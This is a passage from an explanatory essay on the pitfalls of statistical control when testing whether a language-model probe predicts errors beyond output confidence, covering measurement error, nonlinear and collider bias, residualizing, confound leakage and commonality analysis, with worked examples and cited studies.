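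A stricter significance threshold only increases the sample size at which the false effect is likely to appear significant. In the running example with a reliability of 0.9, the false effect has an even chance of being significant at the 0.05 level with about 480 cases. At the 0.001 level, this takes about 1,340 cases, which is still very few for a token-level study. Replication doesn't help much either, since a second team using the same signals on new data should expect the same bias.

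### Three arguments from a significant coefficient

Westfall and Yarkoni distinguish three arguments that researchers make from regressions like these. The simplest, the argument for predictive utility, is that a new construct is useful beyond an old one because its measure still predicts the outcome after controlling for the old measure. For example, an AI evaluator might argue that a model's activations contain information about errors beyond the model's uncertainty, because a probe still predicts errors after controlling for output confidence. All the error rates so far apply to this argument. Carmichael writes that "Survival after controlling for confidence is the bar", but he defines decision quality narrowly, so his claim is more modest than the evaluator's.

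An evaluator who argues for separable constructs concludes that two measures capture different things because each is significant when controlling for the other. For example, if a probe score and a model's stated confidence each predict errors after controlling for the other, the evaluator may conclude that the model has two separate internal signals of uncertainty. Even though this test requires two significant results, two noisy measures of a single construct will pass it in a large enough sample, because each helps average out the noise in the other and so both get some weight in the regression. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8 and their shared construct correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, the chance of wrongly finding two constructs is already over 65 percent with 300 cases.

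Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern in real data. They used data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Psychologists believe that both questionnaires measure the same three traits of extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regressions, the two questionnaires' scores for each trait appeared to independently predict many kinds of behaviour. This almost never happened in latent-variable models, which allow for measurement error.

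Kumaran and colleagues' case against a single internal signal, described earlier, resembles the argument for separable constructs. The gain from adding stated confidence could come from a second internal signal or from a better measurement of the first, and the size of the gain alone isn't enough to tell which.

In an argument for improved measurement, researchers enter two measures of the same thing in a regression, find that only the new one is significant, and conclude that it is better. In Westfall and Yarkoni's example, a new questionnaire about shame predicted symptoms of depression when the older questionnaire did not. An AI researcher might similarly conclude that a probe measures uncertainty better than entropy does because entropy is no longer significant once the probe is in the regression.

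This reasoning is faulty even with perfect measures. Suppose two signals each have a true partial correlation of 0.1 with errors, controlling for the other. With about 385 cases, each has a 50 percent chance of being significant. If the two results were independent, exactly one signal would be significant in half of all samples, and the evaluator would wrongly declare it the better measure. This is even more likely when the signals correlate positively, because a regression that overestimates one coefficient then tends to underestimate the other. Westfall and Yarkoni find that the error rate typically peaks at 50 to 65 percent, then falls towards zero in very large samples, where both signals are nearly always significant. The mistake is therefore more likely in a comparison of a few hundred answers than in a study of 100,000 tokens.

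The right procedure is to test the difference between the two partial correlations directly. It also helps to report how much each signal adds. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does this and concludes that probabilities add little to a probe of the model's hidden states. It supports this conclusion by showing that a regression can recover much of the log-probability from those same states, which is better evidence of redundancy than a nonsignificant coefficient.

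### Estimates instead of tests

Measurement error also biases estimates of an effect's size. Some statisticians reasonably prefer these estimates to tests of whether an effect is zero, because two quantities in the real world are almost never related by exactly zero. Westfall and Yarkoni consider a true partial correlation of 0.01, with both measures having a reliability of 0.4 and correlations of 0.7 between the two constructs and between the control's construct and the outcome. With 100 cases, the average estimate is 0.22, and 95 percent of estimates fall between 0.02 and 0.40, a range that excludes the true value. With 10,000 cases, most estimates would fall between about 0.20 and 0.24, so an evaluator would have a very precise estimate that is about twenty times too large. Bayesian methods don't prevent this unless they model the measurement error.

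### When prediction is all that matters

A better objection is that an operator who wants to catch errors doesn't care about constructs. I think this is right but incomplete.

A University of Toronto textbook chapter says that confounding by omitted variables poses "no problem with pure prediction". Its example is an insurance company that discovers it can predict claims from the music its customers download. The company can use the music without knowing why it predicts claims. Similarly, the probe in the running example does improve predictions made from the noisy control signal.

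But a significant improvement may be too small to matter. With a control reliability of 0.99, the probe in the running example adds about 0.006 percent to the explained variance, no matter how many tokens the evaluator collects.

The reason for an improvement also affects what the operator should do next. At a reliability of 0.7, the control signal explains 25.2 percent of the variance in error severity, and adding the probe raises this to 29.0 percent. Averaging two readings of the control signal with independent noise would explain 29.6 percent, so repeating the old measurement would work slightly better than building the probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a similar result for a probe used to decide which questions a model should decline to answer. An early reading from the probe added nothing measurable once the baseline included the agreement between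 several finished answers. Agreement may contain more than a cleaner reading of confidence, so this doesn't prove that noise produced the probe's earlier gains, but an operator who already samples several answers has little use for that probe.

Operators often want a probe to catch errors that a model makes with confidence. If the probe's advantage comes only from noise in the control signal, it will catch some answers where output confidence overstated the model's certainty by chance, but not errors where the model really is certain, because the probe and output confidence measure the same uncertainty.

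## Can control mislead when the control signal has no random noise?

Controlling for a signal can mislead even when the signal has no random noise, so the problem can affect language models as well as questionnaires. A token probability has almost no random noise. An evaluator who runs the same model on the same prompt twice gets nearly the same probability both times. Its reliability is therefore close to 1, and at a reliability of 1 the formula for the false effect gives exactly zero. But that result depends on four assumptions, all of which can fail for a perfectly repeatable signal: the noiseless signal equals the construct, the relations are linear, the errors in different signals are unrelated, and the construct is a common cause of the probe score and the outcome.

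### Exact measures of the wrong thing

In the derivation of the false effect, the reliability a mattered only because √a was the correlation between the control signal and the construct. Random noise lowers that correlation, but so does proxy error. Suppose output uncertainty has no noise at all but correlates at 0.84 with the model's real uncertainty. The squared correlation is 0.7, and the false partial correlation in the running example is 0.22, just as it was for a noisy signal with a reliability of 0.7. (This supposes that the gap between signal and construct is unrelated to the probe and the outcome.)

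An evaluator should compare the threshold reliability with the squared correlation between token probability and real uncertainty, which nobody can observe. If the threshold is 0.7 and token probabilities are almost perfectly repeatable, the evaluator can't conclude that the probe's unique effect is real, because the squared correlation could still be below 0.7.

In *Statistical control in correlational studies*, Becker, Atinc and colleagues (2015) discuss a study that controlled for nursing home size using the logarithm of the number of beds. Beds are easy to count, but the study did not clearly define size or explain why the number of beds was a better measure of it than the number of patients or employees. They advise researchers to avoid proxies, partly because researchers usually don't know how closely a proxy follows the variable they want to control.

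Controlling for a proxy can also remove too much. Becker and colleagues give the example of using age to control for career stage, which may also remove the effects of job tenure and experience. Similarly, the highest token probability falls both when the model is uncertain and when an answer has several good wordings. If open-ended questions allow more wordings and also produce more errors, then controlling for token probability removes both the uncertainty and part of the difference between open-ended and narrow questions.

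A token probability is also exact only if the prompt stays fixed. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that minor choices, such as how the prompt is phrased, could shift the results by 12 to 85 percentage points when language models label business texts. They explain that small changes in wording or layout alter the model's probability distribution and can flip its answer when two labels are nearly tied. An evaluator who uses one prompt therefore measures the model's confidence exactly for that prompt, but has only one sample of how sure the model is of the fact across different ways of asking.

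### Straight-line control for a curved relation

Suppose the evaluator has no proxy error either, and knows the model's real uncertainty T exactly. T has a standard normal distribution. The probe score rises faster when uncertainty is high:

X = T + 0.5(T² − 1)

and the severity of the error is Y = X + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1. The probe contains no information that T lacks, since anyone who knows T can calculate X.

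The evaluator now residualizes both variables on T with ordinary linear regression. For a normal variable, T and T² − 1 are uncorrelated, so the best straight-line prediction of X is T itself. Subtracting it leaves 0.5(T² − 1), which has a variance of 0.5. The best straight-line prediction of Y is also T, and subtracting it leaves 0.5(T² − 1) plus the noise, with a variance of 1.5. The covariance between these two leftovers is 0.5, so the partial correlation is

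0.5 / √(0.5 × 1.5) = 0.58.

This is larger than any of the false effects that random noise produced in the running example. T alone explains 40 percent of the variance in Y, and adding the probe raises this to 60 percent. Adding T² instead of the probe would also raise it to 60 percent, and the probe would then explain no additional variance.

*Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) recommends this remedy for psychologists, who often "control for age" with a single linear term when the trends they want to remove are curved. *Controlling for confounding variables in correlational research* (Vanhove, 2015) notes that researchers can also use more flexible curves, though these only approximate the true relation. If the effect of one control signal depends on the level of another, the regression also needs an interaction term.

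Output probabilities are especially prone to this error because they must lie between 0 and 1. In the running example, the probe and the severity of error are both linearly related to real uncertainty, T. Suppose the evaluator controls for a probability that is an S-shaped function of T (the cumulative normal curve evaluated at 3T), so that about two thirds of answers have probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9. Each probability corresponds to exactly one value of T, so the signal has lost no information. But the probabilities bunch together at both ends, which lowers their correlation with T to about 0.90 and leaves a false partial correlation of 0.16 between the probe and the severity of error. Transforming the probability to undo the S-curve before controlling for it would remove this false correlation completely.

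Sorting a signal into bins loses information. The table below shows the result in the running example when the evaluator knows T exactly but controls only for which of several equally large bins T falls in.

| Number of bins | Share of the variance in T that the bins capture | False partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

The share of variance captured has the same role here as reliability in the earlier formula, so splitting a perfect measure at its median does slightly worse than using every value of a measure with a reliability of 0.7. Ten bins are much better, but with 10,000 answers the remaining 0.04 is still almost four standard errors from zero.

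### Errors that several signals share

Evaluators often take several signals from the same forward pass (one run of the network over its input), the same prompt or the same judge. A quirk of that source can affect all of those signals. The table below shows how shared errors change the result in the running example, with a control signal of reliability 0.9. In each of the last three rows, the parts of two variables that uncertainty doesn't explain correlate at 0.5. Uncertainty still accounts for everything else the variables have in common.

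| Which variables share errors | Partial correlation of probe and outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| Probe and control | −0.01 |
| Control and outcome | −0.10 |
| Probe and outcome | 0.54 |

The last row could easily occur in practice. Suppose a judge model prefers fluent answers. If an evaluator trains the probe on that judge's labels and then uses the same judge to score the outcomes, the probe will partly learn to detect fluency, and fluency will also raise the scores. Even with a perfect control, the partial correlation would be 0.5, the same as the correlation between the errors.

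If instead the judge supplies both the control and the outcome, its preferences inflate the correlation between them. The regression then removes more than it should, and a probe that measures only uncertainty seems to have a negative unique effect. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which signals share errors.

High average accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. Camuffo and colleagues, drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and others, point out that a language model can label 95 percent of texts correctly and still badly bias a regression if its mistakes are related to the variables under study. They say a likely source of such mistakes is instructions that define a construct poorly, which may lead the model to rely on surface features such as fluency or promotional language.

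### Controlling for a consequence

Regression can't test the running example's assumption that uncertainty causes both the probe score and the errors. Suppose instead that a probe detects when a model internally represents a question's premise as false. This representation lowers the model's output confidence, and low confidence makes the model decline to answer. Suppose the probe score has a correlation of 0.8 with low confidence, and low confidence has a correlation of 0.6 with declining. If the representation affects declining only through confidence, the probe score's correlation with declining is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

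These are the same three correlations as in the running example with a perfectly reliable control, and the partial correlation is again zero. In the running example, zero is the right answer because the probe has no effect of its own. Here, an evaluator who concludes that noticing the false premise doesn't matter would be wrong, since it accounts for all of the 0.48. (An operator who wants only to predict which questions the model will decline can still ignore the probe, because confidence already contains everything it would add.)

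In Vanhove's example, musical people may learn a second language better partly because they listen to more foreign songs, which exposes them to the language. If researchers control for exposure, musical ability might stop predicting language skill even though it helps people learn. Becker and colleagues recount that the educational psychologist Barbara Burks warned about "partialling out too much" in this way in 1926.

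This matters for probes because a model computes its output probabilities last in each forward pass, so they can't cause the activations that a probe reads in that pass. The token the model then picks does affect its later activations. Output confidence is therefore only a proxy for a common cause of the probe score and the error, namely the model's uncertainty, and evaluators have to argue separately that it is a good proxy.

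### Controlling for a common effect

Controlling for something that the predictor and the outcome both influence is worse, because it can create a relation where there was none. Let X and Y be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let

Z = X + Y + noise,

where the noise also has a variance of 1. Z then has a variance of 3 and correlates at 1/√3 with both X and Y. The partial correlation is

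(0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5.

Among cases with the same Z, those with a high X tend to have a low Y, since the two must add up to roughly the same total. Statisticians call Z a collider and the resulting bias collider bias. If the noise in Z has variance s², the partial correlation is −1/(1 + s²), so a more precise control makes the bias worse. The partial correlation is −0.2 when the noise variance is 4 and approaches −1 as the noise disappears.

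Selecting cases can cause collider bias even when the regression has no control variable. Rohrer imagines that rigorous studies and innovative studies are both more likely to be published, and that rigour and innovation are otherwise unrelated. Someone who looks only at published studies, or only at unpublished ones, will find a trade-off between the two qualities. The same bias can affect benchmarks. If their creators keep only questions that models get wrong, and models fail either because a fact is obscure or because the reasoning is long, the kept questions may show a negative relation between obscurity and length of reasoning that doesn't exist in the wider pool.

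Output confidence may be a common effect too. Knowledge of a fact might raise a model's confidence, and so might frequent exposure to similar wording. Among answers with equal confidence, those backed by less knowledge would then tend to have more familiar wording, so a probe for knowledge would seem to detect unfamiliar wording. Rohrer's rule of thumb is not to control for anything the predictor may have caused. An evaluator therefore needs to work out what affects what before running the regression, since the correlations alone won't show it.

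### What the residual measures

Even with the right control, residualizing changes the signal. With one control signal, the correlation between a signal and its residual is √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the signal and the control. If r is 0.5, the residual correlates at 0.87 with the original signal. If r is 0.9, it correlates at only 0.44, so the two share 19 percent of their variance. Calling the residual by the original signal's name may therefore be misleading.

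*The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006) investigated this with data from 696 prison inmates. Some of the inmates completed a questionnaire that measured proactive aggression, which is unprovoked and serves some purpose, and reactive aggression, which responds to a threat or provocation. The two scores correlated at 0.80. The paper compared how each score related to 14 other measures, mostly of personality, using an index that equals 1 when two sets of relations are identical. The proactive score's relations were much more similar to those of the reactive score (0.98) than to those of its own residual (0.41), which is the part of the proactive score left after controlling for reactive aggression.

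Some relations changed direction. One part of a standard psychopathy checklist covers traits, such as callousness, that many clinicians consider the core of the condition. Scores on this part had a weak positive relation with fearlessness. After Lynam and colleagues removed what those scores shared with the part about antisocial behaviour, the relation was negative and statistically significant, contrary to many theories of psychopathy. Reporting the negative relation as a fact about callous people would be a mistake, because it holds for a residual that no questionnaire measures directly.

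Experience doesn't seem to help much in guessing what a residual measures. A later study with almost the same title, *Perils of partialing*, asked researchers in clinical, social and personality psychology to predict how residualized variables, such as anxiety with depression removed, would relate to basic personality traits, and they did poorly. Evaluators are probably in a worse position with probes, which have no questions to read for clues about what they measure. If a probe for uncertainty still predicts errors after an evaluator removes output confidence, the residual could equally be a measure of topic or answer format, though the evaluator may be inclined to call it "hidden uncertainty".

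Reporting how much of the original signal remains after controlling is a useful precaution. Becker and colleagues describe a study of height and earnings that removed gender, age and weight from height. Measured height explained 10 percent of the variance in earnings, and the residual explained 2 percent. But only 40 percent of measured height remained in the residual. The residual may have been closer to a measure of bodily proportions, and finding that people with certain proportions earn more is different from finding that tall people earn more.

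A residual is also not a purer version of the original signal. In *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, Wurm and Fisicaro (2014) show this with data on sentence reading times. Their two predictors were the number of words in a sentence and the number of new arguments (roughly, the new people or things it mentions). In an ordinary multiple regression, words had a significant coefficient of 0.317, and new arguments had a nonsignificant coefficient of 0.664. They then residualized words on new arguments and ran the regression again. The result for words, including the standard error, did not change. The coefficient for new arguments rose to 1.512 and became highly significant, because the regression now attributed everything the two predictors shared to new arguments.

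Wurm and Fisicaro stress that this larger coefficient doesn't control for the number of words at all. An evaluator could make the same error by residualizing a probe score on output confidence, putting the residuals and confidence in a regression, and describing the coefficient on confidence as its effect "controlling for the probe". That coefficient would be the same if they had left the probe out.

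### How removing a control can leak it back in

Machine-learning researchers often residualize every input on a confounding variable and then train a classifier on the residuals. If the classifier is nonlinear, this can add information about the confounder to the inputs instead of removing it. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) named the problem in *Confound-leakage*.

Suppose an evaluator records whether each answer contains a number, coded as 1 or 0, and wants to remove the influence of whether the prompt was long. The average of this input is 0.50 for short prompts and 0.52 for long ones, so it contains almost no information about prompt length. Residualizing subtracts each group's average, which leaves short prompts with values of −0.50 or 0.50 and long prompts with values of −0.52 or 0.48. The correlation with prompt length is now zero, but each of the four values occurs in only one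 group. A linear classifier can't use this pattern, but a decision tree, which splits cases at cut-off values, can recover prompt length perfectly with a few cuts. If long prompts produce more errors, the tree will then predict errors from the variable the evaluator tried to remove.

Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case by treating the outcome itself as the confounder. Removing it from the inputs should have left the classifier with very little information for predicting the outcome. They used banking data to predict which customers would open a term deposit. A small decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 on the original inputs to 0.98 after the removal, although the typical input still correlated at 0.99 with its original version. When they first shuffled the inputs, which destroyed any real information about the customers, the tree scored 0.48 without the removal and 0.99 with it.

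The effect also occurred in a model other than a decision tree. Removing the outcome in this way improved a small neural network's predictions on seven of ten benchmark datasets. The predictions of logistic regression, which is linear, got worse, as they should. Hamdan and colleagues also saw possible leakage in five of the ten datasets when they used weaker, simulated confounders, which had correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the outcome.

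The 2022 preprint of *Confound-leakage* describes an attempt to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 features of people's speech. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after the researchers removed age, sex, education and depression scores. The classifier was probably detecting depression, because removing depression scores alone gave 0.91, and removing them from shuffled speech features still gave 0.84. Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, ran into the same problem in their own research on speech and cognitive tests. They inferred that removing the confounders had leaked information, because their predictions got worse when they left the confounders in.

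An evaluator can check for leakage by training the classifier with and without removing the confounder. Removal usually lowers performance, so an increase needs an explanation. Repeating the removal on shuffled inputs can also help, but it can miss leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, leakage raised the R-squared from 0.29 to 0.42, while the R-squared on shuffled inputs was about zero. Leakage is less of a concern in Di Cicco's study of code correctness, described earlier, because his probe was linear and its AUROC fell when he removed prompt length. A neural-network probe trained after the same removal would need more scrutiny.

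### The case for residualizing

Defenders of residualizing can answer some of these objections. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the residual's coefficient is the same as the original predictor's coefficient in an ordinary multiple regression. Anyone who refuses to interpret residuals should therefore refuse to interpret regression coefficients too, and could no longer ask whether a new signal adds anything to an old one. Wurm and Fisicaro still allow questions about unique explanatory power, and recommend answering them with a multiple regression on the original predictors. They also describe a word recognition study that had a good reason to residualize. It tested whether subjective ratings of a word's frequency add anything to objective counts, so the researchers regressed the ratings on the counts and added the residuals to an almost finished model.

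Controlling for a variable can also uncover a real relation. Lynam and colleagues describe a classic example in which a test of mechanical ability predicted pilots' performance better after researchers controlled for verbal ability. Candidates needed verbal skill to read the test's instructions, which obscured differences in their mechanical ability. Similarly, a probe might respond to a question's topic as well as to the model's uncertainty, and controlling for topic could make it a better predictor of errors. Lynam and colleagues don't object to controlling for variables in general, and they consider the results fairly easy to interpret when the measures are reliable, each measures one thing, and they are weakly or moderately correlated.

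Rohrer similarly defends statistical control as a way to estimate a causal effect from observational data, provided that researchers have identified the common causes, measured them well, and modelled their effects correctly. These conditions are demanding, but some control signals, such as prompt length, come much closer to meeting them than others. If an evaluator claims only that a probe does more than detect prompt length, the token count has no proxy error, because it is exactly what the evaluator needs to control for. Prompt length is also fixed before the model computes anything, so the activations can't affect it. The evaluator can reduce the main remaining risk, a curved relation, by adding curved terms. Output confidence is much harder to defend as a control, because it measures uncertainty imperfectly and the model computes it from the same activations that the probe reads.

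## What do unique and shared variance say about two signals?

Suppose a probe and output confidence each have a unique variance of 0.01. They might both be nearly useless, or they might be near-copies of each other that together explain half the variance in a model's errors. Commonality analysis distinguishes these cases by also measuring shared variance, the explained variance that can't be attributed to either signal alone. Language model researchers have recently begun using the method, including for stated confidence, which a later section covers.

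It became well known through arguments about American schools. The statisticians Newton and Spurrell published a version in 1967 under the name "element analysis", a year after the Coleman report, a huge government survey of how much schools affect pupils' achievement. The report's authors had entered family background into their regressions first and school characteristics second. Anything that both could predict therefore counted as background, and schools seemed to matter very little. Entering schools first would have made them look more important. Mayeske (1973), in *A Study of our Nation's schools*, used commonality analysis to report the overlap as a quantity of its own. (The US Office of Education had issued the study as a working paper in 1969.)

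The order in which predictors enter a regression changes how the explained variance is divided among them, but not the total. *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model* (2020) shows this with a small simulation. Removing from one predictor everything it shared with another raised the other's coefficient, but the two regressions explained the same percentage of variance. Dividing up the total is straightforward only when the predictors are uncorrelated (*Decomposition of Explained Variation in the Linear Mixed Model*, 2022).

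### The three parts

With a probe X and a control signal Z, the parts are

unique X = R²(X, Z) − R²(Z)

unique Z = R²(X, Z) − R²(X)

shared = R²(X) + R²(Z) − R²(X, Z)

and they add up to R²(X, Z). Three signals give seven parts: one for each signal, one for each pair, and one for all three together. In general, k signals give 2^k − 1 parts, which is 31 for five signals and 1,023 for ten. Nobody can interpret 1,023 parts, so researchers often put their signals into two or three groups and treat each group as a single signal.

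The table below applies the formulas to the running example, where the probe has no unique effect beyond the model's real uncertainty.

| Reliability of Z | Unique to probe | Unique to output uncertainty | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.146 | 0.265 |
| 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.193 | 0.290 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.225 | 0.329 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.230 | 0.360 |

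The probe alone explains 0.230 of the variance in every row, because noise in the control signal can't affect it. The probe's unique part and the shared part must add up to that 0.230, so any variance that noise removes from the shared part is falsely counted as unique to the probe. At a reliability of 0.7, this false unique variance is 0.038. Output uncertainty's unique part also falls, from 0.130 to 0.059, but that variance drops out of the total.

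In the top row, the probe has more than twice as much unique variance as output uncertainty, and an evaluator might take this as a sign that it contains more information of its own. But subtracting the second formula from the first gives

unique X − unique Z = R²(X) − R²(Z),

so comparing the unique parts only repeats which signal predicts better alone. Here the ranking flips at a reliability of 0.64, where both signals measure real uncertainty equally well.

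Small samples cause a different error by inflating unique variance. Adding a signal never lowers R² in the data used to fit the regression, so even a useless signal gets some unique variance. With 64 cases, four useless signals would explain about 6 percent of the variance on average.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this by calculating each R² on held-out data. They used the internal representations of Llama 3 70B to predict brain activity in three people viewing pictures of 720 kinds of object, and compared these representations with an embedding (a list of numbers for each object) built from human judgements of similarity. The two had a lot of shared variance, especially in higher-level visual areas, while the embedding had more unique variance in early visual areas. Xu and colleagues also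 divided each R² by a noise ceiling, an estimate of how much of the brain signal any model could predict. This accounts for noise in the outcome but not in a predictor, because it divides all three parts by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged.

### Negative shared variance

The shared part can be negative. Suppose a probe has a correlation of 0.5 with errors, a score for the question's topic has no correlation with errors, and the probe and the topic score have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The probe alone explains 0.25 of the variance and the topic score explains none, but together they explain 0.333. The unique parts are 0.333 for the probe and 0.083 for the topic score, and the shared part is

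0.25 + 0 − 0.333 = −0.083.

Psychologists call this suppression. A quarter of the probe's variance follows the topic and is unrelated to errors. Removing that quarter leaves 75 percent of the variance but all of the covariance with errors, so the explained share rises from 0.25 to 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. The mechanical ability test for pilots in the previous section became a better predictor for the same reason.

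Drawing the parts as overlapping circles is misleading because the shared part can be negative, which a true share of variance can't be. The shared part is a net figure in which overlap and suppression can cancel out. If the probe correlates with errors at 0.6, the control signal correlates with errors at 0.3, and the two signals correlate with each other at 0.8, the shared part is zero (0.36 + 0.09 − 0.45). An evaluator who saw only that zero might conclude that the signals were unrelated.

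Noise weakens suppression too. If half the variance in the topic score were noise, the shared part in the first example would shrink from −0.083 to −0.036. Nimon and Gavrilova (2010), in *Commonality Analysis*, argue that coefficients alone can't fully describe a regression with correlated predictors. In suppression, for example, the topic score is useless alone but useful in combination, and an evaluator needs to know both facts to understand what it does.

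### Shared variance without a common cause

The shared part does not always come from something that both signals measure. It does in the running example, where the model's uncertainty affects both signals and the errors. In the example from the previous section, noticing a false premise lowers a model's confidence, and low confidence makes it decline to answer. The parts there are again 0, 0.130 and 0.230, as with a perfect control, but the shared 0.230 is the effect of noticing the false premise.

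Two signals can share explained variance even when the only thing they have in common is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose errors come equally from faulty recall and arithmetic slips. The probe responds to faulty recall and question length, while output uncertainty responds to arithmetic slips and question length. Question length has no effect on errors. If these three influences are independent and equally strong, then the probe, output uncertainty and errors all correlate at 0.5 with one another. Each signal alone explains 0.25 of the variance in errors and the two together explain 0.333, so the shared part is 0.167, half of what they explain together.

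Three noisy measures of a single construct could have the same correlations. Commonality analysis uses only those correlations, so it can't distinguish the two situations.

### Averaging over orders of entry

Some evaluators prefer to give each signal a single number rather than report a shared part that isn't assigned to any signal. The LMG method, named after the statisticians Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, averages how much each signal adds to R² across every possible order of entry. These averages add up to the total R². They are also the signals' Shapley values, which come from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

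With two signals, LMG gives each its unique part plus half of the shared part. In the running example at a reliability of 0.7, the probe gets 0.134 and output uncertainty gets 0.156. With a perfect control, the figures are 0.115 and 0.245. The probe then adds nothing to output uncertainty, but it still gets 0.115 because it enters first in one of the two orders. LMG is a reasonable way to divide credit for a joint prediction, but it doesn't test incremental validity. A positive share is no evidence that a signal adds anything to the other.

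LMG shares also depend on how many similar signals the evaluator includes. In the running example with a reliability of 0.7, adding an exact copy of the probe reduces the probe's share from 0.134 to 0.083. The copy also gets 0.083, and output uncertainty's share falls from 0.156 to 0.123, although the evaluator has learned nothing new. In a commonality analysis, the copy would reduce the probe's unique part to zero, and the variance the probe explains would count as shared with the copy.

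Dominance analysis tests which of two signals is more useful by comparing how much each adds to R² on top of every possible combination of the other signals. If one adds more every time, it completely dominates the other. Weaker versions of dominance compare averages, and the weakest uses the same averages as LMG. With only two signals, there are no others to combine them with, so the test just compares R²(X) with R²(Z). In the running example, output uncertainty dominates the probe when its own reliability is above 0.64, and the probe dominates when it is below. *Predictive Factors of Kinematics in Traumatic Brain Injury from Head Impacts* (2021) uses both dominance and commonality analysis to compare measurements of head movement. That seems sensible, since commonality analysis shows overlap but doesn't rank the measurements, and dominance analysis does the reverse.

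None of these methods corrects for measurement error, because they all start from the R² values of the observed signals. If noise makes the probe look more useful than it is, averaging over orders of entry spreads that error across the shares without removing it. An evaluator has to estimate the noise and correct the correlations before dividing up the explained variance.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

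All of this assumes an outcome such as the severity of an error. Logistic regression, the usual method for right-or-wrong outcomes, has no exact equivalent of R², so evaluators use a pseudo-R² instead. A common one, from the economist Daniel McFadden, is

1 − (log-likelihood of the model) / (log-likelihood with no predictors).

The commonality formulas still work if the evaluator uses the same measure throughout, but the unique and shared parts can change meaning. Suppose two warning signs are independent and each occurs in half of all answers. The model is wrong 10 percent of the time when neither is present, 50 percent when one is, and 90 percent when both are. An ordinary regression on right-or-wrong outcomes gives each sign an R² of 0.16 and the pair 0.32, so the shared part is zero, as it should be for independent signs. McFadden's measure gives each sign 0.119 and the pair 0.266, so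 the shared part is −0.028. This negative value comes entirely from the choice of scale, not from suppression.

Fitting an ordinary regression to outcomes coded as 0 and 1, called a linear probability model, avoids this problem and keeps the formulas exact. But it assumes the chance of an error rises in a straight line, which is rarely true near 0 or 1. A signal can then get unique variance by fitting the curve that the straight line misses, as in the earlier example of straight-line control. An evaluator could reasonably calculate the parts both ways and be wary of any part that appears only one way.

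### Why language models accept generic statements

People accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than have manes. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve language models to rate the acceptability of 84 such statements from psychology experiments and 732 that occur naturally in text. Each model also rated every statement on six factors. Four came from psychology: how common the property is, how well it distinguishes the kind from others, how characteristic it is, and how striking it is. The other two, whether the statement is factually accurate and whether it claims too much, came from explanations that some of the models had given for their ratings.

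Six factors would produce 63 parts, so Abassy and colleagues put the four psychological factors in one group and accuracy and overclaiming in another, which leaves three parts. On naturally occurring statements that say a kind has some property, the psychological factors explained 42 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-72B's acceptability ratings, and all six factors explained 68 percent. Accuracy and overclaiming also accounted for 96 percent of what the psychological factors explained. Therefore, about 2 percent of the variance is unique to the psychological factors, 40 percent is shared, and 26 percent is unique to accuracy and overclaiming. Across all 36 combinations of model and statement set, accuracy and overclaiming accounted for between 43 and 99 percent of what the psychological factors explained, and for at least 85 percent in 27 of them.

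Commonality analysis is most useful in cases like this. Someone who saw only the 0.02 might conclude that the psychological factors hardly matter for Qwen, even though they predict more than half of what all six factors predict together.

Abassy and colleagues conclude that these factors influence acceptability largely through the model's judgement of whether a statement is true. The shared variance is consistent with that, but it could be just as large if the commonness of a property affected each rating separately. It could also be inflated because the same model gives both ratings on the same −3 to +3 scale.

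They also experimented on six smaller models, shifting each model's activations in the direction associated with each factor and measuring the change in its acceptability rating. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change per unit of shift was 1.65 points for how well a property distinguishes the kind, 1.23 for how common it is, and 1.88 for factual accuracy, compared with −0.09 for a random direction. How well a property distinguishes the kind has little unique weight once accuracy is in the regression, but shifting it still changed the rating, so a small unique part doesn't mean that a model ignores a factor. The shifts were large, though, and the three effects fell to 0.43, 0.72 and 1.28 when they instead gave statements activation values taken from other statements. Neither experiment tested whether the effects pass through a judgement of truth.

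Noise may explain some of the variation between models. The lowest shared fraction, 43 percent, came from OLMo-3-7B on 64 statements from the psychology experiments. That model's ratings also matched people's least closely on how common properties are. Errors in these ratings would move variance out of the shared part, as in the running example. The 43 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from so few statements. Abassy and colleagues averaged ratings across similar models to deal with noise in another analysis, but they used each model's own single ratings to divide the variance.

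### Dividing up correct answers in arithmetic

Language models solve "44 + 22" much more reliably than "forty-four plus twenty-two". In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internals could predict which problems written in words it would solve. They identified the 1 percent of units that contributed most to the model's answers on problems in digits, and called these units the numeric circuit. Then they measured how strongly each problem in English, Spanish or Italian words engaged that circuit.

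For Llama-3.1-8B, they compared this "circuit loading" with four other signals. Two were probes trained on problems written in digits to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The others were the average log-probability of the model's answer and the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before it answered. They entered all five signals in a linear probability model and used LMG to divide its R² among them. Entropy was the strongest of the four comparison signals.

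| Language | Variance in correctness assigned to circuit loading | Variance assigned to entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

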